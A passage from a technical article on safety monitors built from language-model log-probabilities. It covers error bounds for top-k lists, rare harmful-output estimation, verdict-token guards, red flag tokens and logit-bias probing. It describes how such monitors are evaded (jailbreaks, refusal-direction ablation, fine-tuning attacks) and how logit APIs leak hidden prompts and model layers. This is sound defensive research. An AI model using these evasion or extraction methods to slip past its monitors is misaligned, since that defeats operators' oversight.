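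Renormalising the list, as ProbGuard does, keeps the error equally small. Write $C_L$ for the average risk after a listed token and $C_T$ for the average risk after a missing one. Then $C = (1-m)C_L + mC_T$, and

$$|C - C_L| = m\,|C_T - C_L| \le m$$

The same limit applies to any event that depends on the next token. The largest difference between the probabilities that the full distribution and the renormalised list give to any such event is exactly the tail mass. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) proves this for the softmax inside a model's attention layers, where the algebra is identical.

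The error can grow when a monitor restricts the model to listed tokens for several steps in a row. If the tail mass is at most $m$ at every step, the unrestricted model stays on the lists for $n$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-m)^n$. The risk computed from the lists, $C_L^{(n)}$, therefore satisfies

$$|C - C_L^{(n)}| \le 1-(1-m)^n \le nm$$

With a tail mass of 0.002, the bound is 2.0 percentage points over ten steps, but over the 512 tokens of a full continuation it is 64 points, which is too loose to be useful. ProbGuard has to learn the values of $r_i$ in training instead of building up the risk from lists in this way, and the bound doesn't measure how well it learns them. It only shows that the missing tokens need not prevent a good estimate of the risk.

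The tail mass also varies widely. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) measured it for Gemma-2B on 2,000 samples from a reading-comprehension dataset. On average, the top 100 tokens held 96.2% of the probability of the top 1,000, and almost no probability lay outside the top 1,000. A list of 50 would therefore leave out at least 3.8% on average. With a 3.8% tail at every step, the limit over ten steps would be 32 percentage points.

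An interface could avoid this by fixing the total probability of the tokens it returns instead of their number. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) describes a rule that keeps adding the next most likely token until the total probability reaches a chosen level. The list would be short when a few tokens hold most of the probability and long when they don't, and the user would know the size of the error in advance.

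The relevant tail is the one in the distribution the program samples from. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) describes how a higher temperature moves probability onto the tail, so a list computed at temperature 1 understates what an operator misses at 1.5. Top-k sampling instead removes probability from the tail. If the operator allows only the 40 most likely tokens, a list of 50 includes every token the model could write.

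Huang and colleagues tested only lists of 50 tokens. Many commercial interfaces return 20 tokens or five, and nobody has published ProbGuard's accuracy on such lists. With greedy decoding, a list of one token contains just the written token, so the written-token version gives some idea of performance on very short lists. A guard trained on 5 or 20 tokens would probably score between the two versions in the table, which on Qwen is the narrow range from 0.0141 to 0.0159. This is a guess, because the bound covers the loss of information but not how a guard performs on a different input.

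### Harm that is rarer than the tail

An error of 0.2 percentage points matters little when the risk is 30%, but it is 2,000 times as large as a risk of one in a million. Suppose the listed tokens contribute a risk of 0.000001 and the tail mass is still 0.002. The true risk then lies between 0.000001 and 0.002001. If users sent the same request a million times, the operator should expect between one and about 2,000 harmful replies.

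*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives a harmless example of an outcome this rare. When GPT-2 Small continues "Once upon a time", the word "Sorceress" appears within 50 tokens with a probability of 0.0000612, or about one in 800,000 per token. If each top-50 list left out 0.002 of the probability and the word was on none of them, the upper bound would be 9.5%.

Many harmful requests have a small chance of getting a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. The automatic judge may have mislabelled a few of these. A judge that mislabelled one safe reply in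 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests. But Olmo-3-7B's figure was only 17.9% with the same judge, so judge error is unlikely to explain most of Llama's figure.

ProbGuard's training data contain little information about such risks. If one continuation in 10,000 is unsafe, 16 samples will all be safe 99.8% of the time, and the training target will then be zero. Under the standard confidence interval used in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), 16 safe replies out of 16 are compatible with a risk of up to 21%, at 95% confidence. A guard can do somewhat better by averaging over many similar openings, but the usual scores would not show whether its estimates had improved.

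The Brier score is nearly blind to errors of this kind, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. If the true risk is 0.0001 and a guard predicts 0.01, it is wrong by a factor of 100, yet the squared error is 0.000098. Wu and Hilton instead use a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $q$:

$$D(p,q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

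This loss is 3.6 when the guard predicts 0.01 for a risk of 0.0001, and 94 when it predicts 0.0001 for a risk of 0.01. The squared error is the same in both cases, but this loss penalizes underestimating the risk much more heavily. It is infinite when the estimate is exactly zero, which often happens when a search finds no example of the rare event. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a variant that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

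### How researchers measure rare outputs

The probability of a rare output is easiest to measure when the researcher knows its exact words. It is the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens, each given the ones before it. A model can compute all of these in a single pass, without generating anything. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure memorised text. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the original LLaMA 13B model reproduces the next part word for word with a probability of 14.3%, although greedy decoding produces something slightly different.

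Slight variations make the task hard. Two other near-copies of that passage raise the total to at least 35.8%, and there are too many possible variants to check. Sampling is an alternative, but Cooper and colleagues calculate that it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1%-probability output even once, and about 100,000 to estimate a probability of 0.1% reliably.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the exact-text method to dangerous instructions. For each of 19 chemical and biological substances, they wrote one sentence with harmful information and computed the probability that a Claude model would answer a request with exactly that sentence. They then fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small set of requests and used it to predict the highest value in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to predict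 the highest value among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

A top-k list is not enough for this measurement, which requires the log-probability of every token in the harmful sentence. A model that normally refuses gives the sentence's first word very little probability, so that word may be missing from the list. If any token is missing, the list gives no lower bound above zero for the product of the token probabilities. Even with every log-probability, the result covers only one wording. To count every reply with useful instructions, Jones and colleagues had to sample replies and search them for a keyword.

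When the wording of harmful replies isn't known in advance, a program has to find them and a judge has to read them. Short lists of likely tokens can help with the search. Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. Their program follows the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each point, prefers branches whose hidden states resemble those of harmful replies, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. Leaving out branches can only lower the total, so it is a guaranteed minimum as long as the program multiplies the original probabilities rather than renormalised ones.

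In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a keyword check decided which replies were harmful. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 1, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, which showed only that the risk was below 5.2%. The tree search found some and put the risk at 0.00004% or more. In another case, the search found an odd token, "IAA", that had a low probability but was regularly among the ten most likely, and that led to harmful replies whenever the model wrote it. Identifying the token as dangerous required reading the text that followed it, because the list of likely tokens showed only that the model could choose it.

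Angell and colleagues find harmful replies by altering the model's hidden states so that it complies more often. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. A reply that is a million times less likely under the original model counts as one millionth of a reply. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires the model's weights. For one request, they estimated Phi-4's risk at 5 × 10⁻¹². A harmless-looking rewording of the same request had a risk of 0.0015, 300 million times higher, so an exact figure for one prompt is little help in estimating the risk of similar prompts.

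Wu and Hilton estimate how often a small model's top choice is a particular token across random prompts at temperature 0. They study tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion prompts. The top token alone is enough to tell whether the event has occurred. However, their most accurate methods search for prompts that raise the target token's logit, which requires access to that logit and its gradient while the token is still far from the top.

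A user with text-only access can sometimes estimate risk without scores. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often random prompts make a model write extremely long replies. Their program keeps the prompts with the longest replies, generates variations of them, and repeats this with a higher threshold each time. If one prompt in ten passes each of three thresholds, the probability of passing all three is 0.001. The method worked on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 replies per estimate. It requires a behaviour that can be measured by degree, because a safe-or-unsafe label would not show which harmless replies were closest to the threshold. The probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts in the test, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

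## Monitors that watch one designated token

The compliance-refusal margin fails on short lists because most of its hundred or so tokens are unlikely at any given step. A developer can avoid this by choosing one or two tokens in advance and making sure they are likely when the monitor needs them. One way is to ask a model whether a text is safe and read the probabilities of the possible answers, which requires an extra query. Another is to train the monitored model to give a special warning token more probability when its reply turns harmful. A list of 20 tokens is then usually enough to make the decision, though not always to compute the exact score.

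### Asking for a verdict

A guard model such as Llama Guard reads a prompt or a reply and answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The word alone does not show how close the decision was. A monitor can instead read the probabilities of both words at the position where the verdict begins, and divide by their sum:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{p_{\text{safe}}+p_{\text{unsafe}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

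If "safe" has a probability of 0.90 and "unsafe" has a probability of 0.09, the result is 9.1%. The second form uses only the difference between the two logits, so log-probabilities work just as well.

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) checks the reply during decoding. Its program interrupts the reply, puts the text so far into a prompt for classifying it as harmless or harmful, and reads the probabilities of those two words. The model judges its own text without being trained to do so. Even a base version of Llama-3.1-8B, without extensive safety training, could distinguish harmful from harmless text reasonably well.

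A short top-k list is usually enough because the prompt makes the verdict words likely. "Unsafe" is one of two expected answers to a question about safety, though it would be rare in the middle of a recipe. The list comes from the model that gives the verdict, so an operator who gets only text from the monitored model can still run a separate guard model.

Sometimes one verdict is so unlikely that it drops off the list. The table shows what a monitor still knows if the 20th token has a probability of 0.0001, which is then the most that a missing word can have:

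| "safe" | "unsafe" | P(unsafe) | Log-odds of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 9.1% | −2.30 |
| 0.97 | missing | at most 0.01% | −9.18 or lower |
| missing | 0.97 | at least 99.99% | 9.18 or higher |
| missing | missing | unknown | unknown |

If only one of the words "safe" and "unsafe" is missing from the top-k output, the decision is still clear at any ordinary threshold. The monitor loses only the ability to rank very confident verdicts against each other. If both are missing, the model probably did not follow the requested format and started with an explanation. Full logits would still give a ratio, but it would mean little. If "safe" had a probability of 0.00006 and "unsafe" 0.00004, the formula would return 40%, even though the two words together held only a ten-thousandth of the total probability. A monitor should therefore also check the sum of the two raw probabilities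 and treat a low sum as a failed check.

### Verdicts that take several tokens

Some tokenizers split a verdict into pieces. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, multiply the probabilities of the pieces, each given the ones before it, and then divide by the total over all verdicts:

$$s(c) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid \text{input}, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}), \qquad P(c) = \frac{s(c)}{\sum_{c'} s(c')}$$

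Suppose "safe" is one token with a probability of 0.69, and "unsafe" is two tokens, "un" (0.30) followed by "safe" (0.99). Multiplying the two token probabilities gives 0.297 for "unsafe", and dividing that by the total for both labels (0.987) gives a P(unsafe) of 30.1%.

The 0.99 is harder to get than the 0.30 because it belongs to the position after "un". If the model wrote "safe", its lists don't cover that position, so the monitor has to send another query that already contains "un". The monitor could instead use the probability of "un" alone, which is 30.3% here. This works if few other answers begin with "un", but fails completely if both verdicts start with the same token, as APPROVE and REFUSE did in Phi-3.5-mini.

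*GuardianBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice dangers in instructions to robots, scores whole labels. Each answer ends with a safe or unsafe label, and the score is the log-probability of the complete unsafe label minus that of the safe one. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded whole answers, made a Qwen model refuse too often and did too little to correct a Ministral model. The study therefore added a training loss that acts directly on the label score.

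### ProbeLogits

Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, uses verdict words to check what AI agents do. Agents often use tools such as file systems and web services through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. Before a tool call goes through, Son's system asks an ordinary chat model whether the action is dangerous and reads two logits, a method Son calls ProbeLogits. The basic score is

$$s = z_{\text{Dangerous}} - z_{\text{Safe}} - b$$

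The correction $b$ removes the model's general preference for one of the words. Son measures this preference on seven prompts with no content. A separate factor makes the policy stricter or looser. The system converts the score to a probability, blocks the call above 0.90, and allows it with a warning between 0.70 and 0.90. Without the separate factor, 0.90 means that "Dangerous" is nine times as likely as "Safe" after the correction. At startup, the system checks that each verdict word is a single token, and it does not run if it finds no usable pair.

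Son reads the logits directly, but a top-k list that contains both words would give the same score. The method's main weakness is false alarms. With "Yes" and "No" as the verdict words, three models blocked 98% to 99% of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, which contains no harmless ones. XSTest does, with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that resemble them:

| Model | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged | F1 |
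|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 86.4% | 0.649 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5% | 51.6% | 0.749 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 55.6% | 0.740 |

A monitor that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.615, so Qwen's result is only slightly better than no discrimination at all.

The results were better on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. With "Safe" and "Dangerous" as the verdict words, Llama 3 had an F1 of 0.679 on 1,000 messages, compared with 0.675 for Llama Guard 3, which Meta fine-tuned for safety classification. The lead of 0.004 is negligible, because a less compressed copy of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.662, a difference of 0.013 between two copies of the same model. Son concludes that the choice of verdict words matters more than the choice of model.

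Son also tested the complete system, which includes fixed rules, on 101 labelled tool calls. It caught 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without ProbeLogits, it caught only 10 of the dangerous ones. One missed command, which hid every file in a web server's directory by renaming it, scored −1.3. Full logits would not have helped, because the model misclassified the command.

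Each check took 358 milliseconds with Qwen2.5-7B on a desktop processor. At that speed, checking a 500-token reply after every token would add about three minutes, while checking it every 50 tokens would add 3.6 seconds. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, more rounds of checking also make replies safer but slower, so the method uses a small predictor to estimate how many rounds each input needs.

Operators who run the model themselves can save compute by reusing the model's own computation for monitoring. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) trains a verifier that does this and gives every new token a safety score. The verifier needs hidden states, which a list of log-probabilities can't replace. Any guard used on partial replies may miss harmful content when it first appears if it was trained only on finished replies, even if it classifies finished replies well. To address this, the training adds labels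 at random positions within each reply, and a teacher model marks where the unsafe content begins.

### How accurate the probabilities are

A probability of 0.90 from the formula does not mean that nine in ten such texts are unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the calibration of several guards, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table shows some of the results. Log loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the guard gave to the correct verdict. Lower is better in every column.

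| Guard | Calibration error (percentage points) | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard is the study's own model. A guard that always gave a probability of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4 has a much better Brier score than that but a much worse log loss, probably because it gives some wrong answers with extremely high confidence.

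Short lists also make calibration harder to measure on those mistakes. Suppose a text is unsafe, "safe" has a probability of 0.97, and "unsafe" is missing from the list in the earlier example. The squared error is between 0.9998 and 1, so the missing probability barely affects the Brier score. The log loss for that text is at least 9.18 and has no upper limit. An evaluator with short lists should therefore report the Brier score.

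Lamb and colleagues go further and prove upper limits on a guard's future error, measured by both wrong verdicts and the Brier score. Each limit combines the guard's error on the labelled examples with a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe what fine-tuning changed. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 examples, the changes made by standard fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of additional weights, took at least 800,000 bits to describe. The resulting limit was 100%, which guarantees nothing. A far more compact method, which can describe a change to Llama Guard 3 8B in as few as 80 bits, gave limits between 16.9% and 22.6% for five guards, but their actual error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with LoRA.

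The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, but only while the monitored model, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same. It can cover jailbreaks if the labelled examples include them in the right proportion. A new kind of attack changes the mix, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Training a model to raise a flag

Refusal tokens, a method from 2024, avoid the extra query. During training, every reply begins with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. The model learns to write the matching token first, so the probability of the refusal token predicts a refusal before the reply starts. The two tokens should hold nearly all the probability at that position, so a short top-k list is enough. The operator sets a threshold for the refusal token's probability, and a lower threshold produces more refusals. Training with refusal tokens improved the F1 score for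 refusals even when the threshold was not adjusted. Developers can also train separate tokens for different categories of request.

A refusal token indicates what the model is about to do, which is a weakness because a jailbreak that makes the model comply will probably also make it start with the token for answering. In *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens*, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) instead train the model to output a token that indicates harm, which can appear at any point in the reply.

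The training loss has three parts. One raises the probability of the red flag token within harmful replies. The other two penalise departures from the original model's predictions, one on harmless conversations and one on the text that follows a flag. The trained model should therefore write much as it did before, but assign the flag a higher probability when the content is harmful.

The provider reads the designated token's probability at every step and flags the reply if it exceeds a threshold. Xhonneux and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001 for Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5, and 0.01 for Mistral. Flagging a reply only when the model writes the token would be much less sensitive. If the token had a probability of 0.001 at each of 100 steps, sampling would produce it in only 9.5% of replies.

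On all three models, the method stopped nearly all attacks that sampled repeatedly or supplied the opening words of the reply, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The flag often appeared even when the model did not refuse. The method also worked after several turns of harmless conversation, in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, although training used only short, single-turn exchanges.

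Attackers with access to the model's internals did better. By removing the model's refusal direction, they suppressed the flag on Mistral and Phi, but not on Llama. Such attackers could ignore the flag anyway, because they control the program that reads it. A more serious gap is that Xhonneux and colleagues did not test GCG, which could not break the original Llama model. An attacker might be able to find a prompt that gets a harmful answer while keeping the flag's probability low.

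They also considered attackers who use a provider's fine-tuning service to remove the safety training. As a defence, the provider stores the red flag training as a separate set of weight changes and reapplies it after the customer's fine-tuning. This restored much of the protection without significantly reducing what a model had gained from harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems. A version that always put the flag at a fixed position did much worse in this test but nearly as well on the other attacks, so allowing the flag anywhere helps mainly against fine-tuning attacks.

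The designated token can also be one already in the vocabulary. *A2D* (2025) trains diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in any order, to predict the end-of-sequence token wherever harmful text would go. If that token's probability at the first position of the reply exceeds a threshold, the program stops before writing anything. If the reply starts out harmless, the probability rises sharply once the text begins to turn harmful.

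### Thresholds that a short list can check

Whether a customer could run a red flag monitor from a top-k list depends on the threshold. Suppose the 20th and last token on the list has a probability of 0.0001 and the red flag is not listed. The red flag's probability is then at most 0.0001, which rules out an alarm at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.00001, because the probability could be above or below that. Both thresholds that Xhonneux and colleagues used are above 0.0001, so the list would be enough to rule out an alarm at this step.

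When many continuations are plausible, a top-20 list may not show whether a missing flag token is below the monitor's threshold. If the 20th token has a probability of 0.004, the flag can't be above a threshold of 0.01, but it could be above one of 0.001. When the last listed probability is above the threshold, the monitor has to treat the step as a possible alarm, or request the flag's probability by name if the interface allows that.

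There is also a limit that holds at every step. If a token is missing from a list of $k$, at least $k$ other tokens are as likely as it is, and all the probabilities add up to at most 1. The missing token's probability is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A token missing from a top-20 list has a probability of at most 4.8%, so a monitor with a 5% threshold can always determine whether the flag token has reached it. The same certainty requires a list of about 100 tokens for a 1% threshold and about 1,000 for 0.1%. Raising the threshold to 5% would miss replies in which the flag reaches only 1% or 2%. A developer who expects customers to have only the top 20 tokens would therefore have to train the model to give the flag a probability reliably above 5% on harmful text.

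## Getting log-probabilities for tokens of one's choice

Some interfaces accept a logit bias, a number added to a token's logit before sampling. Developers mostly use it to ban or encourage particular words, but a monitor can also use it to try to move the tokens it needs onto the top-k list. Until March 2024, the log-probabilities that OpenAI returned reflected the bias, so a user could work out the original probability of almost any token. OpenAI and Google have since restricted this method. The dependable way to get chosen-token log-probabilities is now to run the model oneself or have its operator return them.

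### Working back from a biased probability

Suppose a token has a probability $p$ that is too low for the list, and the user adds a bias $b$ to its logit alone. This multiplies the token's term in the softmax by $e^b$ and leaves all other terms unchanged, so the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^b}{1-p+p\,e^b}$$

If the bias is large enough, the token appears on the list and the user can read $p'$. Solving for the original probability gives

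$$p = \frac{p'}{e^b - p'(e^b-1)}$$

In the five-token example from the first section, "Sorry" has a logit of −1.0 and would be missing from a top-2 list. A bias of 5 raises its logit to 4.0, the same as that of "Here", and each of the two tokens then has a probability of 39.2%. Since $e^5$ is 148.4, the formula gives 0.392/(148.4 − 0.392 × 147.4) = 0.0043, which matches the original probability of 0.4%.

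A user can bias several tokens in one call, but each biased token lowers the probabilities of the others. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that the formula still works if the $p'$ in the denominator is replaced with the sum of all the biased probabilities. In exact arithmetic, a list of $k$ tokens would therefore give $k$ new values per call.

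Rounding often makes the result inaccurate. The formula depends on how much probability remains for the unbiased tokens, and a large bias leaves almost none. If 20 tokens each have a probability of one in a million, adding a bias of 30 to each leaves about five billionths of the probability for the rest of the vocabulary, and a small rounding error in the listed values can exceed that. A smaller bias avoids the problem but may not be enough to get the rarest tokens onto the list.

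The solution is to keep one place on the list for an unbiased reference token, usually the most likely one. The constant shared by all tokens then cancels, as before, when the user subtracts one log-probability from another. With $R$ as the reference token,

$$\log p_i = \log p'_i - b - \log p'_R + \log p_R$$

In the example, "Sorry" and "Here" have the same biased probability, so those two terms cancel. That leaves −5 − 0.44 = −5.44, as in the original table. One call without a bias gives $\log p_R$. This call isn't needed for the compliance-refusal margin, because $\log p_R$ cancels there.

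The reference token takes up one place, so each call gives $k-1$ new values. Carlini and colleagues compared the two methods with a list of five tokens. The method with a reference token needed 0.25 calls per value and recovered the logits to 23 bits of precision. The method without one should have needed 0.20 calls per value, but it needed 0.64 because they had to repeat some calls with a different bias, and it reached 11.5 bits.

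### The cost of following a reply

For Llama-3.1-8B, computing the margin takes the log-probabilities of 103 lexicon tokens at every step, and the replies in Park and colleagues' experiments were about 64 steps long. With 20 visible tokens, each call gives 19 values, so a step takes six calls and a 64-step reply takes 384. With five visible tokens, a step takes 26 calls and the reply takes 1,664. The few lexicon tokens already on the list don't reduce these numbers.

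The calls for one step can run at the same time, but those for the next step must wait until the model has chosen a token. If a call takes half a second, 64 steps add at least 32 seconds. Making the calls one after another would take more than three minutes with 20 visible tokens and almost 14 minutes with five. Every call must also include the conversation so far. With a 500-token prompt, the 384 calls would send about 204,000 tokens to check a 64-token reply. Providers limit how often a customer can make calls, so a busy service would soon reach its limit.

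This rules out watching whole replies live, even on an interface that allows the method. Park and colleagues' stop rule uses only five tokens, but it would still need 30 extra calls per reply with a 20-token list and 130 with a five-token list. A shorter lexicon would help more. Their five-entry version, which they tested only on Llama, has about a dozen tokens and would fit into one call per step. The extra calls are less of a problem for research on finished replies, because the text is already known and all the calls can run in parallel.

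Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's interface did not always return the same numbers for the same query, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. To combine values from several calls, they had to identify which version had answered each one, which used up a second place on the list. With four versions, the margin would need about 23 calls per step with 20 visible tokens and about 137 with five. A monitor doesn't need an exact copy of the distribution, so it could probably average over the differences.

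Logit bias can reveal token scores even without log-probabilities. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, note that the smallest bias needed to make a token the model's first choice equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. A user can find this gap by trying different biases and looking only at the output text. Carlini and colleagues needed about 10 calls per token with a simple search and 3.7 with their best search. For 103 tokens, their best search would take about 380 calls per step, or more than 24,000 for a 64-token reply.

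### Why providers closed the route

Morris and colleagues wanted to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the instructions that a company places before a customer's message, rather than build a monitor. Using one full distribution per prompt, their method recovered word for word 27% of the prompts given to Llama 2 7B. They also replaced one word in a text with a synonym. Many words later, the likely tokens showed almost no effect, but the exact probabilities of unlikely tokens still differed. These probabilities, which the margin depends on, therefore also contain information about text that a provider may want to keep secret.

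Reading several steps makes it easier to recover the prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) trained a method on 16 steps of a reply. Giving it 32 steps at test time raised prompt recovery by another 5 to 27 percentage points. A monitor that follows a whole reply collects the same kind of data, though for far fewer tokens.

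Full distributions also reveal facts about the model itself, because all the logits are computed from a much shorter hidden state. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the outputs. They also learned that the models' hidden states are 1,024 and 2,048 numbers long, respectively. They found the length for GPT-3.5 Turbo too but withheld it at OpenAI's request. Finlayson and colleagues independently measured it as 4,600 to 4,650, but settled on 4,096 because errors in the data can only make the figure too high and developers usually choose powers of two.

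Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after a 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited how logit bias and log-probabilities can be used together. At OpenAI, the bias no longer affects the returned log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed to this attack.

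Users noticed the change without being told about it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a programmer had been setting the bias of certain tokens to 100 so that the list would show only those tokens. After March 3, the bias still affected which words the model wrote, but it no longer affected the log-probabilities on the list. OpenAI still offers biases from −100 to 100 on some models.

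Old monitoring code can therefore fail without an error message. If "Sorry" is listed at 0.43% and the program assumes that this figure includes a bias of 5, it will calculate a probability of 0.003%, almost 150 times too low. Park and colleagues suggested logit-bias probing more than two years after OpenAI's change, when only the much slower search from text alone could still work on OpenAI's interface.

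*Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* discusses how to get scores for chosen words from GPT-4o mini. One user there claims that the lists also leave out special tokens, such as the one that opens a function call, and that OpenAI rescales the remaining probabilities. If so, the ratios between listed tokens would be correct but the tail mass would not. An operator who wants to monitor tool calls should check this claim, since it is only one user's account.

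Finlayson and colleagues argued against blocking this method. Customers could use full distributions to detect an unannounced change to a model, or to show that a company was selling someone else's open model as its own. The attack exposes only the last layer, and they thought the benefits outweighed the harm. Carlini and colleagues stressed that small design choices in an interface can make an attack possible, and proposed defences including adding noise to the logits and limiting how many biased queries a customer can make for each prompt.

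A lexicon monitor might work with much less than the full distribution. The attack on the last layer needs scores for more tokens than there are numbers in the hidden state, and Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state has 4,096. An interface that returned scores for the same 103 tokens to everyone would provide far too few for the attack. But if customers could name different tokens in each call, they could collect scores for the whole vocabulary by repeating the same prompt. A fixed list approved by the provider would therefore be safer, although even that might reveal something about hidden prompts.

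Noise would also do less damage to a monitor than to an attacker who needs exact values. If a provider added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every logit, averaging ten tokens on each side would reduce the noise in the margin to a standard deviation of about 0.22, far below the error from a 20-token list.

### Naming tokens on one's own server

A person who runs the model doesn't need to do any of this. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, return log-probabilities for chosen tokens at every step, so one ordinary request to either program can replace the 384 calls.

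In SGLang, the user lists the chosen token IDs in a field called `token_ids_logprob`, whose description gives no maximum number of tokens. According to SGLang's *Sampling Parameters*, the user can also request a top-k list of any length and the model's hidden states in the same request.

The equivalent in vLLM is `logprob_token_ids`, which accepts at most 128 tokens per request. The English lexicon fits for all four models Park and colleagues tested, since its longest version has 103 tokens. Adding a second language would probably exceed the limit. The limit comes from the memory vLLM reserves for each request and is not a security measure. A user could still get the score of every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary with 1,000 requests.

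In vLLM, an operator can also get the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary at once by setting the `logprobs` option to −1. With a positive number, the reply contains that many of the most likely tokens plus the one the model wrote, so a request for 20 can return 21. A separate server setting, `max_logprobs`, limits how many a user may request.

Whoever runs the server can also read hidden states, which on average predicted harmful replies better than the margin did in Park and colleagues' comparison. The chosen-token options are therefore most useful when one company hosts an open model and another monitors it. The host can return a hundred log-probabilities per step without giving the customer access to the model's internals.

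### Before or after temperature and bias

Two servers can return different log-probabilities for the same token at the same step. Temperature, logit bias and other settings change the distribution before the server picks a token, and the server can record log-probabilities before or after these changes. A monitor whose threshold is based on one kind will make mistakes if it receives the other.

vLLM has a setting for this called `logprobs_mode`. Its raw values come from before these changes. In the processed modes, vLLM returns the final values, after temperature, top-k or top-p sampling and all other adjustments. (Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen probability.) The developers wanted the final values for reinforcement learning, which needs the probabilities that the program actually sampled from.

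The monitor must compute the margin from raw log-probabilities. If the operator samples from only the 40 most likely tokens, the processed log-probabilities of all other tokens are minus infinity. The monitor then loses usable values for most of the lexicon, as it would with a short top-k list, even though it requested those tokens specifically. If the operator changes only the temperature, the monitor can recover the raw margin by multiplying the processed margin by the temperature.

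Repetition penalties cause a less obvious problem. They lower the logits of tokens the model has already written, and most long replies contain the common words in the refusal lexicon. If the server records scores after applying the penalty, the refusal mean falls as the reply goes on, and the model seems increasingly likely to comply.

SGLang's parameter description does not specify whether chosen-token log-probabilities are computed before or after temperature and bias are applied, but an operator can find out with two short tests. The first is to request the log-probabilities of two tokens for the same prompt at temperature 1 and again at temperature 2. If the difference between them halves, the server applied the temperature before computing them. The second is to add a bias of 5 to one of the tokens. If the difference changes by 5, the values include the bias. The operator should set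 the temperature explicitly in normal use too, because SGLang by default takes it from a configuration file that comes with the model, which may set it to a value other than 1.

### Sending one number instead of the distribution

A server could also calculate the margin itself and return only the result. The table compares how much data each option returns for Llama-3.1-8B, at four bytes per number. The top-20 list needs 40 numbers per step because it has to identify each token as well as give its value, whereas the other options can return values in a fixed order.

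| What the server returns | Numbers per step | Bytes per step | Reply of 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 128,000 | 512,000 | 32.8 MB |
| Top-20 list | 40 | 160 | 10 kB |
| 103 chosen tokens | 103 | 412 | 26 kB |
| One margin | 1 | 4 | 256 bytes |

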